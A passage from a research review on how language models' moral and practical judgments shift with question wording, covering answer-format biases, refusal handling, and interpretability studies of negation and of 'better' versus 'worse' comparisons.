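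Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval now included zero. It fell by similar amounts with numbers and with plus and minus signs. Luna's pull toward the word "no" grew from almost none (−0.03) to −0.29. Ordinary variation between runs can't account for the drop in verdict attachment. When Huang gave Luna identical prompts days apart, individual answers often changed, but its average stance moved by only about 0.001.

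Huang therefore limits the +0.42 to questions that swap "approve" and "oppose". This substantial limit suggests that verdict attachment depends on how the question proposes the action, rather than being a fixed trait of Luna.

The two Claude models' apparent biases grew instead, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. In most cases they now rejected both available courses of action, which is harder to defend than neither approving nor opposing one of them. Since neither question had a negative verb, trouble with the meaning of "oppose" can't be the main cause.

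#### Letting the models answer in their own words

The trouble with the answer format raises the question of whether the models have a stable view at all. Huang had them state in their own words what they would do, instead of answering yes or no or choosing a letter. Other models then read each reply and recorded which course of action it favored. The replies, about 23,000 in all, came from 21 of the 23 configurations.

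Models from two families read the replies, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and they never recorded opposite decisions in the more than 22,000 cases where both found one. Across the dilemmas, the decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of how acceptable each course was, with a correlation of 0.87 for the median configuration.

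The agreement with the ratings is the most useful part of this check because the rating task calls for a different kind of answer. A tendency to answer no to everything would not explain why a model ranks the dilemmas in the same order in both tasks. The high rate of decisions is weaker evidence against neutrality, since at least one of the prompts begins "You must decide" and asks for a single course of action.

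Huang's success with model readers fits fairly well with Elkins and Chun's warning about them, because model readers seem dependable when a reply takes a side and less so when it doesn't. Huang's readers disagreed only about whether a reply contained a decision, never about which side it took, and Huang's blinded check of 120 difficult cases found the same weakness. Elkins and Chun's model coder also made this kind of mistake, recording abstentions as verdicts.

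### "Wise" and "unwise"

A model that rarely calls an action wise may have high standards for acting, or it may just be biased toward the word "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (October 2026) separates these explanations for practical rather than moral questions about tools. For example, one question asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room, and another asks the same about a dangerously wet room.

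The researchers worked out the right answers from what each tool does, and exactly half of them are yes. They then reversed the question in three ways for 16 open models, asking whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it and whether using it was a mistake. A cautious model should mostly answer no to "wise" and yes to the reversed questions, while a model biased toward the word "no" should answer no to all four.

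Both kinds of model turned up. Three Gemma models, phi-4 and Mistral-Small-24B said yes to only 19% to 36% of the "wise" questions, and to 75% to 90% of the questions with "unwise" or "mistake". Their low opinion of the tools survived the change of wording, so their caution was not just a preference for one answer word. (It was still excessive, since half of the tools were the right ones to use.)

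Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B answered "yes" to 15% to 20% of the "wise" questions. They also answered "yes" to 9% to 26% of the reversed questions, except for one model at 43%. The researchers split each model's apparent caution into a threshold for acting and a preference for "no", much as Huang separates stance from bias. The preference accounted for nearly all of these four models' apparent caution. Most of the other twelve models were still cautious after the researchers corrected for this preference, although some of those estimates were unreliable.

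As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on a model that returns a probability instead of text, so it has no answer word to prefer. As expected, its estimated preference was close to zero.

A model that misread "unwise" as "wise" would say yes to both questions about equally rarely, so its totals would look much like those of a model that favored "no". But a model that understood the question and favored "no" would call harmful tools unwise more often than helpful ones, while one that missed the negative prefix would call helpful tools unwise more often.

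### What could carry over to "which is worse"

The largest bias in these experiments, the pull toward the word "no", has no direct counterpart in a choice between two actions, because a question like "Which is morally worse, reporting the student or dealing with him privately?" can't be answered with "no". The Claude models also showed this pull when neither question contained a negative word, so it isn't evidence that they would misunderstand "worse". The position and label biases could carry over to such a choice, but a researcher can balance the order and labels of the options.

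Verdict attachment doesn't apply to a "which" question either, but it could apply to a yes/no question such as "Is reporting the student worse than dealing with him privately?" A model that tends to answer yes would do so here, and might also answer yes when asked whether reporting is better. A test of "better" and "worse" should therefore ask the model to name an action, and keep yes/no questions for a separate comparison.

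Polarity blindness is the fault most likely to carry over to questions about "worse" and "better", since a model that overlooks "not" or reads "oppose" as "approve" might also read "worse" as "better". It could explain the small models' answers in Elkins and Chun's experiment, but so could a preference for "disagree". Huang's results count against it as the main explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers. If that model had read "oppose" as "approve", it would have answered yes to both questions about actions it favored and no to both about actions it didn't. Instead, it was biased toward "no" throughout, even though it rated several of the actions, including assisted dying, as more acceptable than the alternative.

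Luna also appears to have distinguished the two verbs. Huang averaged its answers over "approve" and "oppose" to cancel format effects, and the resulting stances had a correlation of 0.92 with its acceptability ratings across the dilemmas. If Luna had always confused the verbs, the averaging would have left no stance to compare. The correlation doesn't rule out occasional confusion, which would shrink all of the stances without changing their order.

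The results from the five cautious models in the tool experiment are the most encouraging evidence here. "Unwise" and "mistake" are negative evaluations, like "worse", and these models mostly reversed their answers to match. But they judged one practical action at a time, so they didn't have to keep track of which of two actions a negative word applied to.

A moral test of easy pairs could miss a format bias. In Huang's data, Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased partly because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. The pull toward "no" doesn't seem limited to well-known dilemmas. For Haiku 4.5, it was −0.49 on ten further dilemmas, five of them written for the study, compared with −0.40 on the original set.

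Huang's free-text method would suit such a test well. The model could describe in its own words the action it considers morally worse, and a second model that hadn't seen the question could record which action the reply describes. Because the model wouldn't answer with a letter or a yes or no, a mismatch between its answers to "better" and "worse" would be much easier to attribute to the question itself.

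## Why a model's two answers might not match

Suppose a researcher runs the missing experiment, and a model names reporting the student as better in 80% of runs and as worse in 50%. The excess share is 0.30, so the answers are inconsistent, but there are at least six possible explanations. Because the experiment is missing, the predictions below are inferred from each explanation, and all the evidence about mechanisms comes from related tasks.

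### Six explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the model sometimes overlooks the word "worse" and picks the action it favors (polarity blindness). If so, the favored action's excess share grows with the strength of the model's preference and stays with that action when the order of the options is swapped.

Position or label bias can produce the same 0.30 in a test that doesn't balance order and labels. The model may even contain a good judgment that isn't used in its answers, as with the smallest models in the size comparisons by Lehmann and colleagues.

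A model could also read "worse" correctly but still tend to name the action it would recommend. Its answer would then reflect both that tendency and the instruction to name the worse action, and would look much like the answer of a model that had overlooked the word.

The fourth explanation applies Shafir's account of choosing and rejecting to models. On this account, a model gives more weight to advantages when asked which action is better and to drawbacks when asked which is worse. This favors naming the "enriched" option, which has more of both, in answer to both questions. If neither action has both advantages and drawbacks, there is nothing to reweigh, and the model should name one action as better and the other as worse.

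Alternatively, the model may take "worse" to mean something other than "lower in the ranking", such as "more harmful" or "the one I would refuse to do". This is most likely when both actions are good, as with the two kindnesses to a lonely neighbor. An enriched option will often have a positive excess here too.

Finally, the mismatch may come from how the researcher counts the answers rather than from the answers themselves. If the model refuses one question more often than the other, dropping the refusals can create an excess.

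| Explanation | Options change places | Weak or strong preference | Both good or both bad | One option enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model overlooks "worse" | Excess stays with the favored action | Zero at a tie, largest when strong | No difference | Positive only if the model favors it |
| Position or label decides | Excess moves with the place or label | Largest near a tie | No difference | No effect once order and labels balance |
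| Pull toward the endorsed action | Excess stays with the favored action | Zero at a tie, may shrink again when very strong | No difference | Positive only if the model favors it |
| Unequal weighing | Excess stays with the enriched action | Largest near a tie | Small if neither action is mixed | Positive, even if slightly disfavored |
| "Worse" means something else | Excess stays with the same action | No fixed pattern | Larger when both are good | Often positive |
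| Dropped refusals | Excess usually stays, but order can change refusals | Usually largest when mild | Probably larger when both are seriously bad | Depends on which answers the model withholds |

### Telling the explanations apart

Overlooking "worse" and being pulled toward the endorsed action are hard to tell apart, because both give the favored action a positive excess in either order. Strength of preference may help distinguish them. Suppose a preference of strength *d* gives log-odds of *d* for naming the favored action as better and −*d* for naming it as worse. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so zero means a probability of 50%.) Suppose also that the pull adds 0.5*d* to the log-odds of naming that action under either question. The log-odds are then 1.5*d* for "better" and −0.5*d* for "worse", so a strong enough preference still produces the right answer to both questions.

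The table compares this model with one that overlooks the word "worse" in a quarter of its answers. The first column shows how often each model would call the favored action better if the model had no fault.

| Favored action named better, without any fault | Excess from overlooking "worse" | Excess from the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 88% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 98% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
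| 99.97% | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A large excess on obvious cases would therefore be evidence against a weak pull, but not against a strong one. If the pull added more than *d*, the model would usually name the favored action as worse, and more often as its preference grew.

A change in the answer format would separate the two better. The researcher could tell the model to decide which action is worse and then give the letter of the *other* one. A model that favors reporting should now answer with the letter for reporting. The pull works in favor of that answer, so the mismatch should disappear. A model that overlooks "worse" will settle on reporting as the better action and then give the letter for the private route. (The extra step may confuse some models, so the same format needs a trial on questions like "Which building is shorter?")

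| Test | Separates | Does not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap order and labels | Position or label bias from the stable preferences and readings | Overlooking from the pull |
| Compare near-ties with obvious cases | Overlooking from unequal weighing | Overlooking from a strong pull |
| Make the enriched action slightly less attractive overall | Unequal weighing from overlooking and from the pull | Unequal weighing from a different reading of "worse" |
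| Define "worse" as "lower in the overall ranking" | A different reading from unequal weighing | Overlooking from the pull |
| Ask for the letter of the other action | Overlooking from the pull | Unequal weighing from a different reading |
| Count refusals as a third answer | Dropped refusals from mismatches among complete answers | The other five from one another |

The enriched action should be only slightly less attractive, since unequal weighing can tip only close decisions.

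### How dropped refusals create an excess

Suppose a researcher asks each question 100 times and gets these answers.

| Question | Names X | Names Y | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is morally better?" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| "Which is morally worse?" | 40 | 30 | 30 |

If the researcher drops the refusals, X gets 40 of the 70 remaining "worse" answers, or 57%. Its excess share is then 0.60 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.17, which looks like a real effect given a standard error of about 0.08. The stance is 0.03, so the model seems to have almost no preference.

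But suppose all 30 refusals replaced answers naming Y, because the model might call X better but decline to call Y worse. Without the refusals, it would have named X as worse 40 times and Y 60 times. Those answers are perfectly complementary, with a stance of 0.20, so the excess of 0.17 is an artifact of the refusals.

We can't tell from the counts which answers the refusals replaced. If they had all replaced answers naming X, X's "worse" share would be 70% and its excess 0.30. If they had replaced answers naming X and Y in the same 4:3 ratio as the surviving answers, the excess of 0.17 would be correct. The data are compatible with any excess from 0 to 0.30, and a researcher should report that range.

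Counting refusals as a third answer makes the imbalance visible. X then has an excess of zero and Y has an excess of −0.30, because the model names Y in 40% of "better" runs and 30% of "worse" runs, which add up to 70% rather than 100%. In a complete forced choice, the two excesses would be equal and opposite. Here they add up to minus the sum of the refusal rates for the two questions.

In this example, the model refuses half the time when it would otherwise name Y as worse. If that rate stays the same, the false excess falls from 0.17 when the preference for X is 60% to 0.08 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. Obvious cases, which are the best for detecting polarity blindness, would therefore hide this problem.

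#### Refusals that depend on wording

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model refuses to answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) reports this effect for yes/no questions about a single action. When a prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs. When the prompt asked instead whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, the model said yes in 99% of runs.

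Dropping the unclear replies would not have solved the problem. Only 14 of the 31 clear answers to the first question were yes, so apparent support for pulling the lever would be 45%. Himmelreich concludes that the non-answers masked a disposition to pull the lever and that researchers need to analyze them.

He attributes the non-answers to the advisory wording, "Should I". The wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also said yes in every run of a version that described the scenario in full and otherwise kept the original question. "Should I" and "Is it permissible" are different questions, so part of the change could be a change in judgment.

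The order of the answer words mattered too. In the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people requires pushing someone to his death, the reasoning model o3 refused in 55% of runs when the prompt asked for "Yes or No" and in 28% when it asked for "No or Yes". The additional answers were nearly all no. Dropping refusals makes little difference here, since yes accounts for 11% of the remaining answers in one order and 8% in the other. In general, the effect of dropping refusals depends on which answers they replace as well as how many there are.

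A mismatch can also appear because the two questions were asked on different days. Himmelreich found that the same version of GPT-4o said yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of runs on March 5 and 14% on March 14. A researcher who asked about "better" one week and "worse" the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of the wording. Mixing the two questions within each session avoids this.

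### A reasoning trace that wavers over the question

*Sparks of Rationality* by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), which studies how induced emotions affect models' decisions, includes an example of a model's written reasoning in which the model is unsure whether to name the better or the worse option. The prompt tells the model to make a financial choice between $105 tomorrow (A) and $100 today (B), and allows "A, B, or Indifferent" as answers. It doesn't contain the word "better" or "worse".

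Qwen-3-8B produced the trace while the researchers were adding a vector to its internal activity to induce an emotion, apparently fear. The trace begins with an attempt to work out which option is worse, followed by repeated questions about whether the user wants the better or the worse one. It ends with the answer B.

The model's answer of "B" indicates a preference for $100 today if B was given as the better option, but for $105 tomorrow if B was given as the worse one. A data set containing only the letter would hide this ambiguity.

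Without the added vector, the model read the same prompt as asking which option was better and answered "Indifferent". Tak and colleagues had turned off random sampling, so the intervention plausibly caused the difference between these two traces. But we can't tell whether fear made the idea of a worse option more prominent or the vector just disrupted the model. The trace misquotes the prompt and repeats an instruction that appears only once in the prompt. One example from a deliberately altered model can't show how often ordinary models misread a clear question about "worse".

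Even a large set of reasoning traces would need careful interpretation. If a model writes "the question asks which is worse" and then names the action it has just defended, it probably did not overlook the word "worse". A trace that never mentions whether the question asks for the better or the worse action is less informative, because the written reasoning may leave out whatever decided the answer.

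### Evidence from inside models

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which parts of a model affect its answer. They run the model on two prompts, copy some internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. They can also *ablate* a part, which means disabling it or replacing its output. Both methods test for causes. A *probe* is a classifier trained to extract information from the model's activity. It can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

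#### A model can register "not" and still answer wrongly

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on whether a model overlooks a word or is pulled toward another answer, in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They gave six open models sentences to complete, such as one about an animal that is "not an amphibian", and compared the scores each model gave two possible completions. The models scored the right completion higher for 92% to 97% of prompts without "not", but for only 45% to 58% of prompts with it.

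Adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the prompt pairs, but the shift was often too small to change which answer ranked first.

The researchers then disabled attention, which carries information between words, in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Accuracy with "not" rose to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they measured accuracy on, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Still, this is causal evidence that later layers were promoting the wrong answer.

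If "worse" works in a similar way, a model could process the word and still appear to have polarity blindness. That behavior would be closer to a pull toward the endorsed action. The analogy is loose, though, because the pull in this experiment came from associations such as the one between "amphibian" and "frog", not from endorsing an action. The study also covers only explicit negation, while "worse" is a familiar word with its own meaning.

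Other work on negation supports the idea that several parts of a model compete. Yoon and colleagues traced attention heads and neurons that suppress the original answer, and others that promote particular alternatives. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that disabling certain heads in that small, older model made it much less sensitive to negation on the main test set. Disabling the same heads made it more sensitive on a second set, so they can't be a general negation mechanism.

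*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) used patching on political statements rewritten to reverse their polarity. In Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, activity in the middle and later layers at the end of the prompt had the strongest effect on the answer. The experiment included only pairs of original and rewritten statements on which the model's stance reversed as expected, so it helps show where in the model successful reversals happen but can't show what goes wrong when the stance fails to reverse.

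#### Finding the larger number

To name the worse of two actions, a model has to compare them and then pick the one the question asks for. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by asking it for the larger of two numbers and patching activations between prompts.

In one experiment, researchers copied activity from a prompt with the numbers 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. The model then answered 3, because the copied activity carried the information that the *first* number was larger, not the number 60 itself. A group of 12 neurons in two neighboring layers did much of the comparing. This is causal evidence, but the researchers claim only that changing this activity can change the answer, since the model may have other ways to compare numbers.

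The researchers did not ask for the minimum, so we don't know whether the model would reuse the same comparison and take the other number. Patching could test this. In a prompt asking for the minimum of 3 and 10, the right answer is 3. If the researchers copied in the signal that the first number is larger, a model that reuses the comparison should switch to 10, the second number. If the signal only means "name the first number", the model should still answer 3. A model that reuses the comparison could show polarity blindness if it compared correctly but then failed to take the other option.

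#### Moral judgment and the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of 14 open models that produce moral judgments. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that five people had checked, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, others by another standard such as prudence or etiquette, and others only in how good a thing or situation was. They gave the models each phrase with and without the word "morally" and measured how strongly each model preferred positive words like "acceptable" to negative ones like "wrong".

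They had found ten attention heads in each model that moved its moral answers. Patching showed that these heads mattered about equally for moral judgments and for judgments by other standards. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio between the heads' shares of the effect for the two kinds of judgment was 1.00, with a 97.5% interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Ablating the heads removed about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better phrase.

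The researchers also examined *features*, recurring patterns in a model's activity that an automated method extracts. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active for a phrase about a harvest after steady rain as for moral phrases, if the harvest phrase ended in "is morally", and they were nearly inactive for moral phrases without "morally".

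If a model uses the same mechanism to apply different standards, one that mishandles "morally worse" might also mishandle questions about which of two acts is ruder or less prudent, which a researcher could easily test. The findings about features also call for caution, because a pattern that appears with "morally worse" may be caused by the word "morally" rather than by the polarity or the actions.

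The link to a choice between two actions is weaker. Liga and colleagues presented the phrases as options A and B and had the models complete "I choose Option". For moral pairs, ablating the ten heads had more effect than ablating any random set of ten in only 6 of the 14 models. In the main experiments, they didn't ask the models which option was worse, so the results show what causes certain moral verdicts but not why a model's answers to two questions might not match.

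#### Opposites and reversed relations

If a model reads "worse" differently than intended, defining the word in the prompt might help. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on this too much. The researchers redefined words as their opposites within a game and found that the usual meaning still weakened the models' preference for the right answer. Patching in activity from a neutral context at the redefined word, its new meaning and the later question restored nearly all of the lost preference, which shows that activity at those places can control the effect. These results may not carry over to "worse", because the five models were small (1 to 2 billion parameters) and making "hot" mean "cold" is much harder than clarifying that "worse" means "lower in the ranking".

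Models may also represent the two directions of a relation unequally. "A dog is a kind of animal" and "animals include dogs" describe the same relation from opposite ends. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trained probes to recognize such relations and then reversed the word order. Accuracy fell by 0.24 to 0.29 for the specific-to-general relation, but by only 0.07 to 0.09 for the general-to-specific one. These probe results are correlational, and when the researchers patched the features behind the probes' predictions, they found strong effects only in Llama 3.1. Models could also represent "better" and "worse" unequally, but the experiment didn't test those words.

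### How well the evidence fits each explanation

Position and label bias have the most direct support, since researchers have repeatedly found them in moral choices. Answer words can have just as strong an effect. In Himmelreich's trolley test, GPT-4o-mini kept answering "yes" even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". A mismatch in an unbalanced test is therefore a reason to suspect these biases first.

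If a mismatch remains after balancing and favors the preferred action, the model may have overlooked the word "worse" or been pulled toward the preferred action. Research on negation makes both explanations plausible, but the second somewhat more likely, because the models tested were usually sensitive to "not" even when they answered wrongly. However, nobody has shown the same for "worse", and a model could process "not" well but miss "worse".

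There is less evidence for unequal weighing. The human finding that inspired it replicated poorly, and none of the work on model internals tests whether drawbacks count for more when the question asks which is worse. The argument that the two questions mean different things is mainly linguistic, and it is strong for pairs of good acts but weak for pairs of wrongs. A researcher who has kept the refusals can easily check whether dropping them caused the mismatch.

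Several of these faults can also occur together and cancel out. Suppose a model favors a plain action over an enriched one in 90% of its "better" answers. If it overlooked the word "worse" in 10% of its "worse" answers, the plain action would have an excess of 0.08. If unequal weighing gave the enriched action an excess of the same size, the total would be zero and the model would appear to have neither fault. Varying the enriched action's drawbacks while keeping the wording fixed could expose both faults, because the two effects would change at different rates.
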